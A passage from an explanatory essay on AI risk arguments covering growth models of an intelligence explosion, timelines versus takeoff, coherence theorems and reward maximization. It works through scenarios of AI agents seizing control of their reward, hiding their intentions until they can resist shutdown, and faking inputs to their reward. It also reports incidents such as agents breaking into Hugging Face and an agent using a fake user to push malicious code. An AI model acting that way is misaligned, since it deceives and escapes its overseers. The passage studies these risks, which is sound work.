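The supplement to the 2026 paper has a more general equation, which economists use for innovation in other industries:

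dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality and E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work on it at once, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A rises when λ is greater than β. The simple formula above is the case where λ is 1.

This is Bostrom's equation with both terms filled in. Optimization power is E^λ, and recalcitrance is A^(β−1), which is constant when β = 1. Benthall objected that recalcitrance might rise in proportion to intelligence, which corresponds to β = 2. With λ = 1, that gives r = 0.5 and linear growth. The dispute used to be about how to picture intelligence, and is now about the values of λ and β.

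### Estimates of r and their weaknesses

Anson Ho and Whitfill estimated r in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

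A β of almost 1 matches the constant recalcitrance that Bostrom assumed, so all the acceleration comes from λ being greater than 1. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers working at the same time achieve about 2.6 times as much. Growth models of this kind normally keep λ at 1 or below because researchers get in each other's way, and Chan and colleagues list duplicated work among their frictions. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r at its average of 1.39 lengthens the 17 months to about 23. Progress still accelerates, but the 17-month figure depends on an estimate of λ that looks too high.

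Chan and colleagues also point out that the existing estimates rely on training efficiency, which is hard to convert into a number of researchers. The efficiency of running a finished model would be easier to convert, because halving the cost of running it lets a company run twice as many copies. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the two measures.

The historical data also come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly. Some gains attributed to better ideas may have depended on the extra chips, in which case r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. But the estimates of r could also be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. They may also give too little weight to greater ability, since a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one brilliant one.

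Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each subfield, a rough proxy that could make their estimate of r too high or too low. Economists have tested equations like this one on industries where technology improves by a few percent a year, so applying them to an intelligence explosion means extrapolating far beyond those growth rates.

### What AI systems now contribute to AI research

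The companies report that AI is doing a fast-growing share of their work. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI systems do with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Google reports that it uses AI in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task".

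Writing code is only part of research, so writing 80% of the code does not mean making 80% of the progress. The productivity figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected vary widely by measure. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a self-reported gain of about four times, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These figures cover different groups of people, and none comes from a controlled trial. Cunningham and colleagues found the size of the gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

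AI systems have an uneven record on research tasks. They generally beat people on well-defined optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging. OpenAI's GPT-6 could not complete some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers finish in hours or days. In one demonstration, an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than for the main programme. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in how AI systems choose problems and carry out the work.

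Observers can see this record as either the beginning of Good's feedback loop or ordinary software tools. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the second view with programmers moving from machine code to modern languages and accountants moving from paper to spreadsheets. IFP, an American think tank, concluded that the evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but that researchers understand much less about how far automation would speed up AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and states that this has not happened and is not inevitable.

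### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, tried to measure the loop as it works now, while people still do much of the research. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

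Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research plays the same role as r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, lower than Ho and Whitfill's estimates, because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the number of chips have all roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 when they measure capability on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores.

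The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from what companies report about their engineers, that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Multiplying the three terms then gives about 0.6, below the required 1. By this estimate AI is speeding up research, but the acceleration would die out without more people and chips.

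This does not contradict Chan and colleagues, whose calculation concerns a future in which AI does all the research. They accept that the gains have not yet reached the threshold and expect newer systems to be approaching it. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

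Their paper also explains how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that one a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, and the other kind accounts for nearly all of what remains. Progress speeds up for a while and then slows, unless AI learns to improve the other kind too.

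Acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs AI systems to get better at finding better algorithms, which computers can check quickly, but not at running a business or persuading voters. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in algorithms could accelerate while progress in broader abilities does not. This matters for the classical argument because Good's conclusion concerns a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so a system that is superhuman only at making AI training cheaper would not be a superintelligence.

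### How short each cycle can become

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to the mathematics of the explosion. With r fixed above 1, the equation that Chan and colleagues use reaches infinity in a finite time. With their central values, this happens after about 19 months, less than two months after progress becomes ten times faster. Chan and colleagues do not expect this to happen, because they say r must eventually fall. But the last of the nine doublings in their calculation takes only about two weeks, while a single training run now takes months.

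The key quantity in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) is the generation time, which is how long a system takes to produce an improved version that can start the next cycle. Equations like the one above leave out this delay because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord proves that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, capability never reaches infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Reaching infinity would require the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period.

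Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. On the faster computers they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. If a cycle can never take less than three months, speed settles into four doublings a year, a sixteenfold annual improvement, and never becomes infinite.

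Ord therefore expects an explosion to have phases. Progress starts at the pace human researchers set, accelerates as AI shortens the cycle, settles at a fast and steady rate once the cycle cannot get shorter, and levels off as the system approaches the limits of its hardware, data or basic design. He also points out that many recent models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence, and a vast number of AI workers could have the same blind spots as one.

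Ord concludes that measuring r today cannot settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because the outcome depends on how r behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached. An r above 1 is some evidence that an explosion is possible, but it cannot show that one has begun, nor can an r below 1 rule one out. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

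Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter and Legg, also question whether there will be a single step change when AI reaches human level. They think progress might keep accelerating, and that the future may be better described as a series of large changes across many areas of science and technology.

Ord does not think his result makes self-improvement safe. Even if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Safety research and public deliberation would have less time to keep up, each new model would differ more from the last, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead.

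## Short timelines in place of a fast takeoff

Ord's warning concerns the pace of progress once AI does the research. In public, Hinton and Bengio have more often talked about how soon advanced AI will exist. A timeline is the estimated time until AI reaches a stated ability, such as matching people at most cognitive work. Takeoff is the passage from roughly that level to superintelligence, and the classical writers feared a fast one, lasting days, weeks or a few months. Neither a short timeline nor a fast takeoff implies the other. For example, human-level AI could arrive in three years and take another twenty to become superintelligence.

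People confuse short timelines with a fast takeoff partly because many forecasts give only the total time to superintelligence, which combines the wait for human-level AI with the takeoff that follows. A forecast of superintelligence within ten years rules out a thirty-year takeoff, but the takeoff could still last nine days or nine years.

### What a fast takeoff contributes

In the classical argument, a fast takeoff supports four claims:

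- Nobody gets a clear warning. AI looks harmless until shortly before it is too powerful to stop.
- Developers cannot learn from failures. The most useful systems to study resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm, and in a fast takeoff they exist only briefly.
- Institutions have no time to react, since no legislature passes a law in a week.
- One project ends up far ahead. A lead of a few months is decisive if the leader reaches superintelligence before its rivals reach human level.

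A short timeline supports the claim about institutions nearly as well as a fast takeoff does, and it gives a reason to expect unfinished safety research. It does not explain why there would be no warning, because even five years of steady progress would include visible failures. It also does not explain why one system would have no rivals, since several companies could reach the same point at about the same time. It partly supports the claim about learning from failures, because fewer years leave fewer failures to study.

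Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system hides its aims until it is strong enough to act, would remove warnings whether the takeoff was fast or slow. Bengio and colleagues use a milder version of that idea in their 2024 *Science* paper. They write that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that advanced systems might behave differently during evaluation.

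### Why safety work may be late

The *Science* paper argues most directly that safety work could come too late. Spending on training the leading models was tripling every year, while only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The paper notes that more computing power improves capabilities but does not solve the safety problems in the same way. Society took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and Bengio and colleagues warn that for AI "decades could be too long". They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

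On timing, they ask readers only to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people across many critical domains "within the current decade or the next", that is, by about 2040. A reader can accept this premise without expecting AI to do so by then.

The argument also needs a premise about how long the safety work will take, and nobody has a good estimate. The paper concedes that technical work may not solve the problems in time. How alarming a timeline seems depends on how hard someone thinks the problems are, since five years may be enough if they are easy and even fifty would not be if they are insoluble. The time needed for regulation is easier to predict. In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio argued against waiting until people understand superhuman AI better, because societies adapt slowly and governments are slow to make policy.

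### How Hinton and Bengio changed their estimates

Bengio used to think superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away. In 2023 he cut this to 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence, because language models had gained so much ability simply by getting bigger. Hinton shortened his estimate from 30–50 years to 5–20, according to AIM's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years*.

Soon after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, Bengio wrote in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that many leading researchers thought human-level AI could be as little as a few years or a decade away. He also cited other experts' estimate that takeoff could take a few months to a few years. The estimate assumed that companies would run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated AI researchers, and he stressed that this was not guaranteed.

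In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that superintelligence could emerge in 4 to 19 years. PPC Land, a marketing news site, called this estimate a significant acceleration. In November 2026 he said that AI could be more intelligent than people in 3 to 10 years, as the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported.

| When | Who | Estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bengio | Superhuman AI in 5–20 years | 2028–2043 |
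| 2023 | Hinton | Superintelligence in 5–20 years | 2028–2043 |
| April 2025 | Hinton | Superintelligence in 4–19 years | 2029–2044 |
| November 2026 | Hinton | AI more intelligent than people in 3–10 years | 2029–2036 |

In calendar years, Hinton's 2025 estimate was slightly later than his 2023 one. The main change since then is that he no longer thinks a long wait is possible. The estimates also describe slightly different things, since an AI could be more intelligent than people without being far more intelligent.

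The estimates are also not independent. According to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, Hinton said in November 2026 that he had until recently expected the dangers in about a decade, and that he began to consider a much earlier date after he learned of forecasts by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Their agreement that the danger is close is therefore weaker evidence than two separate judgements would be.

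By October 2026 Hinton thought only a year or two might be left to prepare regulation and safety tests if capabilities kept rising quickly and AI began to help build its successors, as Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports. He wanted developers to have to prove a system safe before release, as drug companies must do for a new medicine.

The scientists replaced fast takeoff with short timelines as the reason safety work and regulation would be late, but they did not drop fast takeoff entirely. In his FAQ, Bengio worried most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm and runs it on the huge data sets and computing resources that already exist. He wrote that people would have a chance to adapt if intelligence grew slowly enough.

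### A worked example

Suppose that safety research needs 15 more years of work, that it continues during the takeoff, and that AI becomes dangerous only when it reaches superintelligence. All the figures here are invented. The work is finished in time if

(years until human-level AI) + (length of takeoff) ≥ 15

| Case | Years until human-level AI | Length of takeoff | Total | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
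| A | 10 | 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 10.1 | About 5 years late |
| B | 10 | 8 years | 18 | 3 years early |
| C | 3 | 8 years | 11 | 4 years late |
| D | 20 | 0.1 years | 20.1 | About 5 years early |

Cases A and B have the same timeline, and the slow takeoff removes the danger in B. The takeoff in C is as slow as in B, but human-level AI arrives so soon that the work is still late. Short timelines can therefore replace a fast takeoff in the argument, as long as the only problem is too little time.

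The calculation shows Case D as safe because it assumes that every year is equally useful. If 4 of the 15 years of work require experiments on human-level systems, the takeoff must also last at least 4 years. Case D then fails despite its 20-year wait, and a longer wait before the takeoff would not help.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* builds on the same point. It argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should be willing to give up some years before takeoff for a slower one. In the example, human-level AI in 11 years with a 4-year takeoff would be safer than case D, although superintelligence would arrive 5 years sooner. The trade makes sense only if faster progress now slows the takeoff. The essay argues that a slow takeoff is more likely with short timelines, but the feedback loops described in the previous section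 could also speed up a takeoff that starts early.

The example also assumes that nothing terrible happens before superintelligence. Bengio wrote that an AI could be a major threat without surpassing people at every task. If systems in case B could seize control three years into the takeoff, the safety work would have only 13 years and would be finished two years too late.

### Whether gradual progress gives usable warnings

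Christiano was for years the best-known defender of a slow takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI first, and that system would already transform the economy and military power. Under his proposed test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

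Even a "slow" takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in four years, means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten about the two men's debate, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The objection to the classical argument is that if weaker systems come first and people use them everywhere, their failures will be smaller and will come while people can still correct them. Developers would fix each kind of fault before the next generation, and governments would respond to accidents they had seen. Yudkowsky doubted that weaker systems would change the world so much before powerful AI exists. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, thought that their disagreement was mostly about this period.

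Even gradual progress in AI may give little economic warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but has no major effect on output until it is nearly transformative. Short timelines make this more likely. If output is to double within a single year by 2030, Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling to have begun by 2026, and there is no sign of one in economic growth.

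People drew opposite conclusions from one failure, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Some took it as a sign of what is coming, while others said that the agents were only following instructions and that critics were treating software like people, according to the Bengali newspaper Ajker Patrika (2026), which reports an interview Hinton gave to the Guardian. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips behind the boom, said that all of Hinton's predictions had proved wrong. The timelines above cannot yet have proved wrong, because none of them gives a date before 2028. Huang himself estimated that superintelligence was five years away, according to AIM.

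Still, Ajker Patrika also describes hurried meetings in the US Congress after the incident and a spreading view that something must be done. Hinton attended a closed Senate briefing and came away slightly more hopeful, although he noted that the senators who came were the ones who already worried about AI. People can take a warning seriously and still disagree about what to do, or act too slowly, so the reply that they may ignore warnings is too simple.

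Gradualists face a harder problem, which is that fixes may not work. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures in Toronto, says that developers who penalize cheating sometimes get models that cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take control. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude did treat people as an obstacle. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports from Christiano's lecture that the agent posted malicious code and then used a fake user to persuade the person responsible for the software to accept it.

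Christiano now sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within 6 to 12 months. He also expects much faster progress in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research. This forecast is far more alarming than his earlier one, but the events he describes fit his old view rather well, because weaker systems failed first, in public, and the failures grew more serious. He no longer has any confidence that this sequence leaves enough time, and he argues that developers should probably slow down now.

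### Current forecasts

Expert timelines still differ by decades. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (2025), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Hastings-Woodhouse found that insiders at AI companies commonly expected superintelligence in two or three years, while the median guess among machine learning researchers was a couple of decades. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (*AGI is Still 30 Years Away*), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to run the research group Epoch AI, put human-level AI three decades away.

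Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, thinks AI could fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031 and reach superintelligence by 2032 or 2033, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026). That gap of about two years is far longer than the classical fast takeoff. Tom Davidson of Forethought had earlier modelled a similar transition, estimating about three years from AI that can do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and less than one more year to significantly superhuman systems, as Astral Codex Ten reports.

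Forecasts can also go out of date within months. In June 2026 Hinton predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade (Fortune, 2026). By November Christiano was arguing that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the field had seen in the previous decade (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He thought machine learning research could see similar gains, though he called it messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power.

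Bengio and colleagues proposed that governments write rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, so that requirements tighten if progress is fast and relax if it slows. This lets governments make policy without settling on a date, but it works only if takeoff is not too fast. Regulators must be able to detect that AI has reached those capabilities and then have time to enforce the rules before the next generation of systems arrives.

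## Reward maximization in place of expected-utility coherence

The classical argument uses expected-utility coherence to explain why a capable system would act against people. This is the claim that agents which avoid self-defeating choices must act as if they were maximizing the expected value of one utility function, which scores every outcome. Bengio and Cohen instead start from how companies train AI, arguing that a system trained to obtain reward may go on seeking it in ways its designers never wanted.

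### The coherence argument

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked when an agent's choices among gambles fit a single scale. They proved that the choices fit whenever the agent's preferences obey four rules:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
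- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B, as long as the other half of the gamble is the same.

For such an agent there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, and the agent always picks the gamble with the higher value of

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

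where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. Suppose an agent likes apples best and cherries least, and set u(apple) = 1 and u(cherry) = 0. If it is indifferent between a banana and a 70% chance of an apple with a cherry otherwise, then u(banana) = 0.7, and it will refuse to swap the banana for a 60% chance.

The theorem describes agents that obey the rules but gives no reason to obey them. Money pumps are supposed to provide one. An agent with circular preferences might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and be willing to pay $1 for any swap it likes. If it starts with an apple and $100, it will pay $1 to swap the apple for a cherry, $1 to swap the cherry for a banana, and $1 to swap the banana for an apple. It then has an apple and $97, and after 33 rounds it has an apple and $1.

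An agent like this follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation (Rohin Shah, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, 2018). Here the better strategy is to refuse every trade.

Omohundro inferred that a self-improving system would notice losses of this kind and rewrite itself to stop them. Yudkowsky added that an AI much more intelligent than people would already have noticed and stopped any waste of resources that people could see. So a sufficiently capable AI should look to people like an expected-utility maximizer, whatever is going on inside it. The argument does not depend on any facts about neural networks or training, so if it works, it applies to any capable agent.

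### Objections and replies

Shah, who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, accepted the mathematics but denied that it implies anything about goals. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes its utility perfectly if the history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it did has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. The same construction works for any behaviour, so coherence rules none out. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this part of Shah's case. Paperclip maximizers are alarming because their utility depends on the state of the world, and the theorem doesn't imply that an agent has a utility function of that kind.

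One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, agrees that Shah's argument is sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The robot example works only because the utility function is defined over complete histories of the world. Nobody can money-pump the robot, because it has no preferences about fruit or money. Once an agent cares about things it can hold, trade and lose, consistency limits what it can do.

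Grace (2021) therefore defended a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent that already cares about some outcomes, but inconsistently, loses a little through each inconsistency. When it repairs one, it usually pursues those outcomes more steadily. Pressure toward coherence then strengthens goals a system already has. This claim survives Shah's objection, but it does not explain how the system came to have goals.

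The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI risk often cite "coherence theorems" showing that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. His 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes its four axioms as given and does not mention dominated strategies. Money pumps are a good argument against circular preferences, but a much weaker one for completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to rank any two options or be indifferent between them.

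Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Rome and a job in Paris, and a $1,000 bonus for Paris does not change this. The agent has no ranking of the two jobs, because if it were indifferent between them, it would prefer Paris with the bonus. If it holds the Paris job with the bonus, swaps it for Rome, and then swaps Rome for Paris without the bonus, it loses $1,000. It can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already given up, in which case it refuses the second swap and stays in Rome. It then avoids the dominated result even though no single utility function describes its preferences.

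A reader of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of building money pumps. Others thought his definition was too strict. They count any result of the form "an agent that avoids this kind of self-harm has that kind of consistency" as a coherence theorem, and plenty of those exist. That is a fair point about terminology, but someone still has to show that a capable machine must obey each rule, and nobody has clearly done so for completeness.

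Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety reported in 2025 that the larger a language model was, the better a single utility function fitted its stated preferences. Their method made the models choose between two options each time, so it could not easily reveal the missing rankings Thornley has in mind.

### Training for reward

Reinforcement learning starts from something simpler than a theorem about rationality. A system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that most leading AI systems now go through some training of this kind. Its formal aim is to maximize expected discounted reward, which Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, write in the form

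V = E[(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)]

r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Multiplying by 1 − γ only rescales the total, so that a reward of 0.6 at every step has a value of 0.6.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system can earn a reward of 0.6 at every step forever by working honestly. Alternatively, it can earn nothing for 50 steps while it takes control of the machinery that issues its reward, then give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ per step, the second plan is worth γ⁵⁰ of the maximum possible return, compared with 0.6 for honest work.

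| γ | Value of honest work | Value of taking control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.605 |
| 0.999 | 0.6 | 0.951 |

A system takes control if it is far-sighted enough and otherwise works honestly. If an attempt to take control might fail and leave the system with nothing, the attempt's expected value is proportional to its chance of success. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the attempt is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 63%.

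A system that maximizes V is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is discounted reward. So the scientists reach a special case of the classical premise in a different way. Their version is easier to test because it specifies the system's utility function.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's six assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would tamper with its reward even if its designers could measure exactly what they want. Cohen explained the central thought experiment on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In it, a magic box has a screen that shows a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number, and the computer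 passes it to the agent as reward.

The agent has to work out what its rewards depend on. They might depend on the number on the box, as the designers intend, or on the number that reaches the camera. The two have always matched, so past rewards fit both explanations. The argument then needs six assumptions:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. It will therefore think of the camera explanation.
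2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. Since its future reward depends on which explanation is right, it has a reason to find out.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers prefer. An agent that has only ever played chess might have one, because a world of chess games is simpler to describe than a computer simulating them. An agent that works in the real economy already has to understand computers and people.
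4. Testing is cheap. The agent could hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera and see what reward arrives.
5. If nobody can conceive of a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably do it. This applies to gaining lasting control over its own reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that can be won. The opponents here are the people who would want to stop it.

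The card settles the question because the reward is whatever the camera reads. The agent receives a 1 while the box shows something else, which refutes the designers' explanation. Cohen and his co-authors make the general point by distinguishing a message from what it refers to. When people send a reward to signal that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

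An agent that controls its own reward still has to keep that control. More energy and better defences always make it slightly more likely that the high rewards will continue, so the agent never has enough, and people need the same resources to live. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen* page, Cohen wrote that this kind of reward tampering "would likely lead to the extinction of biological life".

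The sixth assumption has the same role as decisive strategic advantage in the classical argument. Bostrom relied on an intelligence explosion to explain how a system would become stronger than its opponents, but Cohen does not explain this. By "sufficiently advanced" Cohen means able to take over the world if it tried, and he does not expect human-level systems to qualify. His argument is therefore compatible with a slow takeoff and with many rival systems, but it does not show that a system that strong will ever exist. Someone who expects human defences to improve as fast as AI can accept the first five assumptions and reject the sixth.

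Designers could also avoid one of the other assumptions. Cohen and his co-authors discuss several ways to do this but worry about all of them. A short-sighted agent, like the one with γ = 0.9 in the table, would not find the experiment worthwhile, but it would also be bad at the long projects many companies want agents for. An agent that imitates people, or picks at random from the better half of the things a person might do, would be less likely to try anything so strange, but it might also be less capable.

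Ebtekar and Cohen have since designed a reward-maximizing agent that avoids novelty. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it assigns some probability to their falling to a large negative number. After long experience of good rewards, it therefore expects an untried scheme to offer little gain and risk a large loss. When its predicted value drops to −1 or lower, it hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, and that, for any kind of event with a short enough description, its reward-seeking part will not cause such an event before a mentor does. The proofs build on Hutter's theory of an ideal learner, which no computer can run exactly, so they do not directly apply to a language model.

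### From reward hacking to reward tampering

Bengio and his co-authors distinguish two failures. In reward hacking, an AI exploits a loophole in its objective, much as a company finds legal ways to avoid tax. In reward tampering, it takes control of the mechanism that issues the reward, which is closer to a company changing the tax law.

Their analogy is a bear cub that does tricks for fish. The training works while the cub is small, but a grown grizzly realizes that it can take the fish from the trainer's hand and has no reason to care about the tricks. An AI that understands computing could similarly notice that each of its past successes ended with a high number in some memory location, and that writing to that location would be enough to "succeed" at every future task.

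Because the discount formula counts future rewards, the AI needs its reward to keep coming. For that, people must not switch the computer off, and the machine needs electricity and spare parts indefinitely. The AI would have to secure these against human interference. Until it could, it would behave well and hide its intentions, because discovery would end the plan. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, with continued reward as the motive.

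Cohen's agent learns about the camera by experiment, but Bengio and his co-authors think an experiment is unnecessary. They argue that an AI that never had a chance to tamper during training could still work out later where its rewards had come from, and they call this the only correct way for it to generalize. They also claim that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the rewards it anticipates even when no more arrive. Their argument depends heavily on this claim, because a language model in everyday use usually receives no rewards.

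Whether tampering is the best strategy also depends on the agent's design. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), distinguish rewriting the reward function from feeding it false inputs, as with the card and the camera. They describe design principles that together remove the incentive for both. One is to have the agent judge every possible future by its current reward function. The agent would then gain nothing by switching to a function that gives everything the maximum reward, because its current function doesn't reward the switch. Hutter also co-wrote this paper, so he contributed to both the case for expecting tampering and one of the proposed remedies.

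### Whether trained systems seek reward

Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, rejects the idea that training for reward produces a system that wants reward. He argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is a number the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If that computation was about fixing the user's program, training makes the system better at fixing programs and perhaps more inclined to do it. The system need not care about the number, just as most people decline heroin even though they know it would stimulate their brain's reward system more than anything else in their lives.

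Cohen replied that any agent that succeeds across many unfamiliar settings can pursue reward deliberately. For example, an agent that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times must find out what raises the score and then do that to play well. Having learned that this works, it would consider pursuing reward in other settings too. He thinks people resist heroin because evolution directly gave them other drives, which a pure reinforcement learner would lack.

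Cohen's reply shows that a very capable agent must be able to pursue reward when a task requires it, but not that it will do so against its user's wishes when the task doesn't. Today's language models are also not pure reinforcement learners. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of human text, which gives them many habits and goals, good and bad, before reinforcement learning begins. In this respect they resemble people more than they resemble Cohen's idealized agent.

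Even if Turner is right, the reward machinery may not be safe. His collaborator Quintin Pope pointed out that an AI with goals other than reward would probably still want control of the button that issues rewards, to stop further training from changing those goals. That motive comes from instrumental convergence.

Russell uses the addiction example to argue the opposite. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* describes a 2026 podcast in which Russell observes that dopamine normally helps people find food and company, but that drugs can hijack it, with results he calls "a personal extinction". Both sides have a point, since some people become addicts and most do not. They disagree about which group a trained AI will resemble.

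Russell also discusses the newer reasoning models, which developers train with "verified rewards". A program gives these rewards when it can check that an answer is right, for example because a proof is valid or code passes its tests. Gardels reports Russell's view that such models pursue an objective relentlessly, by whatever means are necessary. Russell thinks AI is entering a stage where a system will achieve its objectives whether or not they match what people want. That seems too strong as a description of present systems, given the debugging tasks they still fail. But his claim is about objectives in general, so it does not depend on the answer to Turner.

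### Experiments on reward hacking

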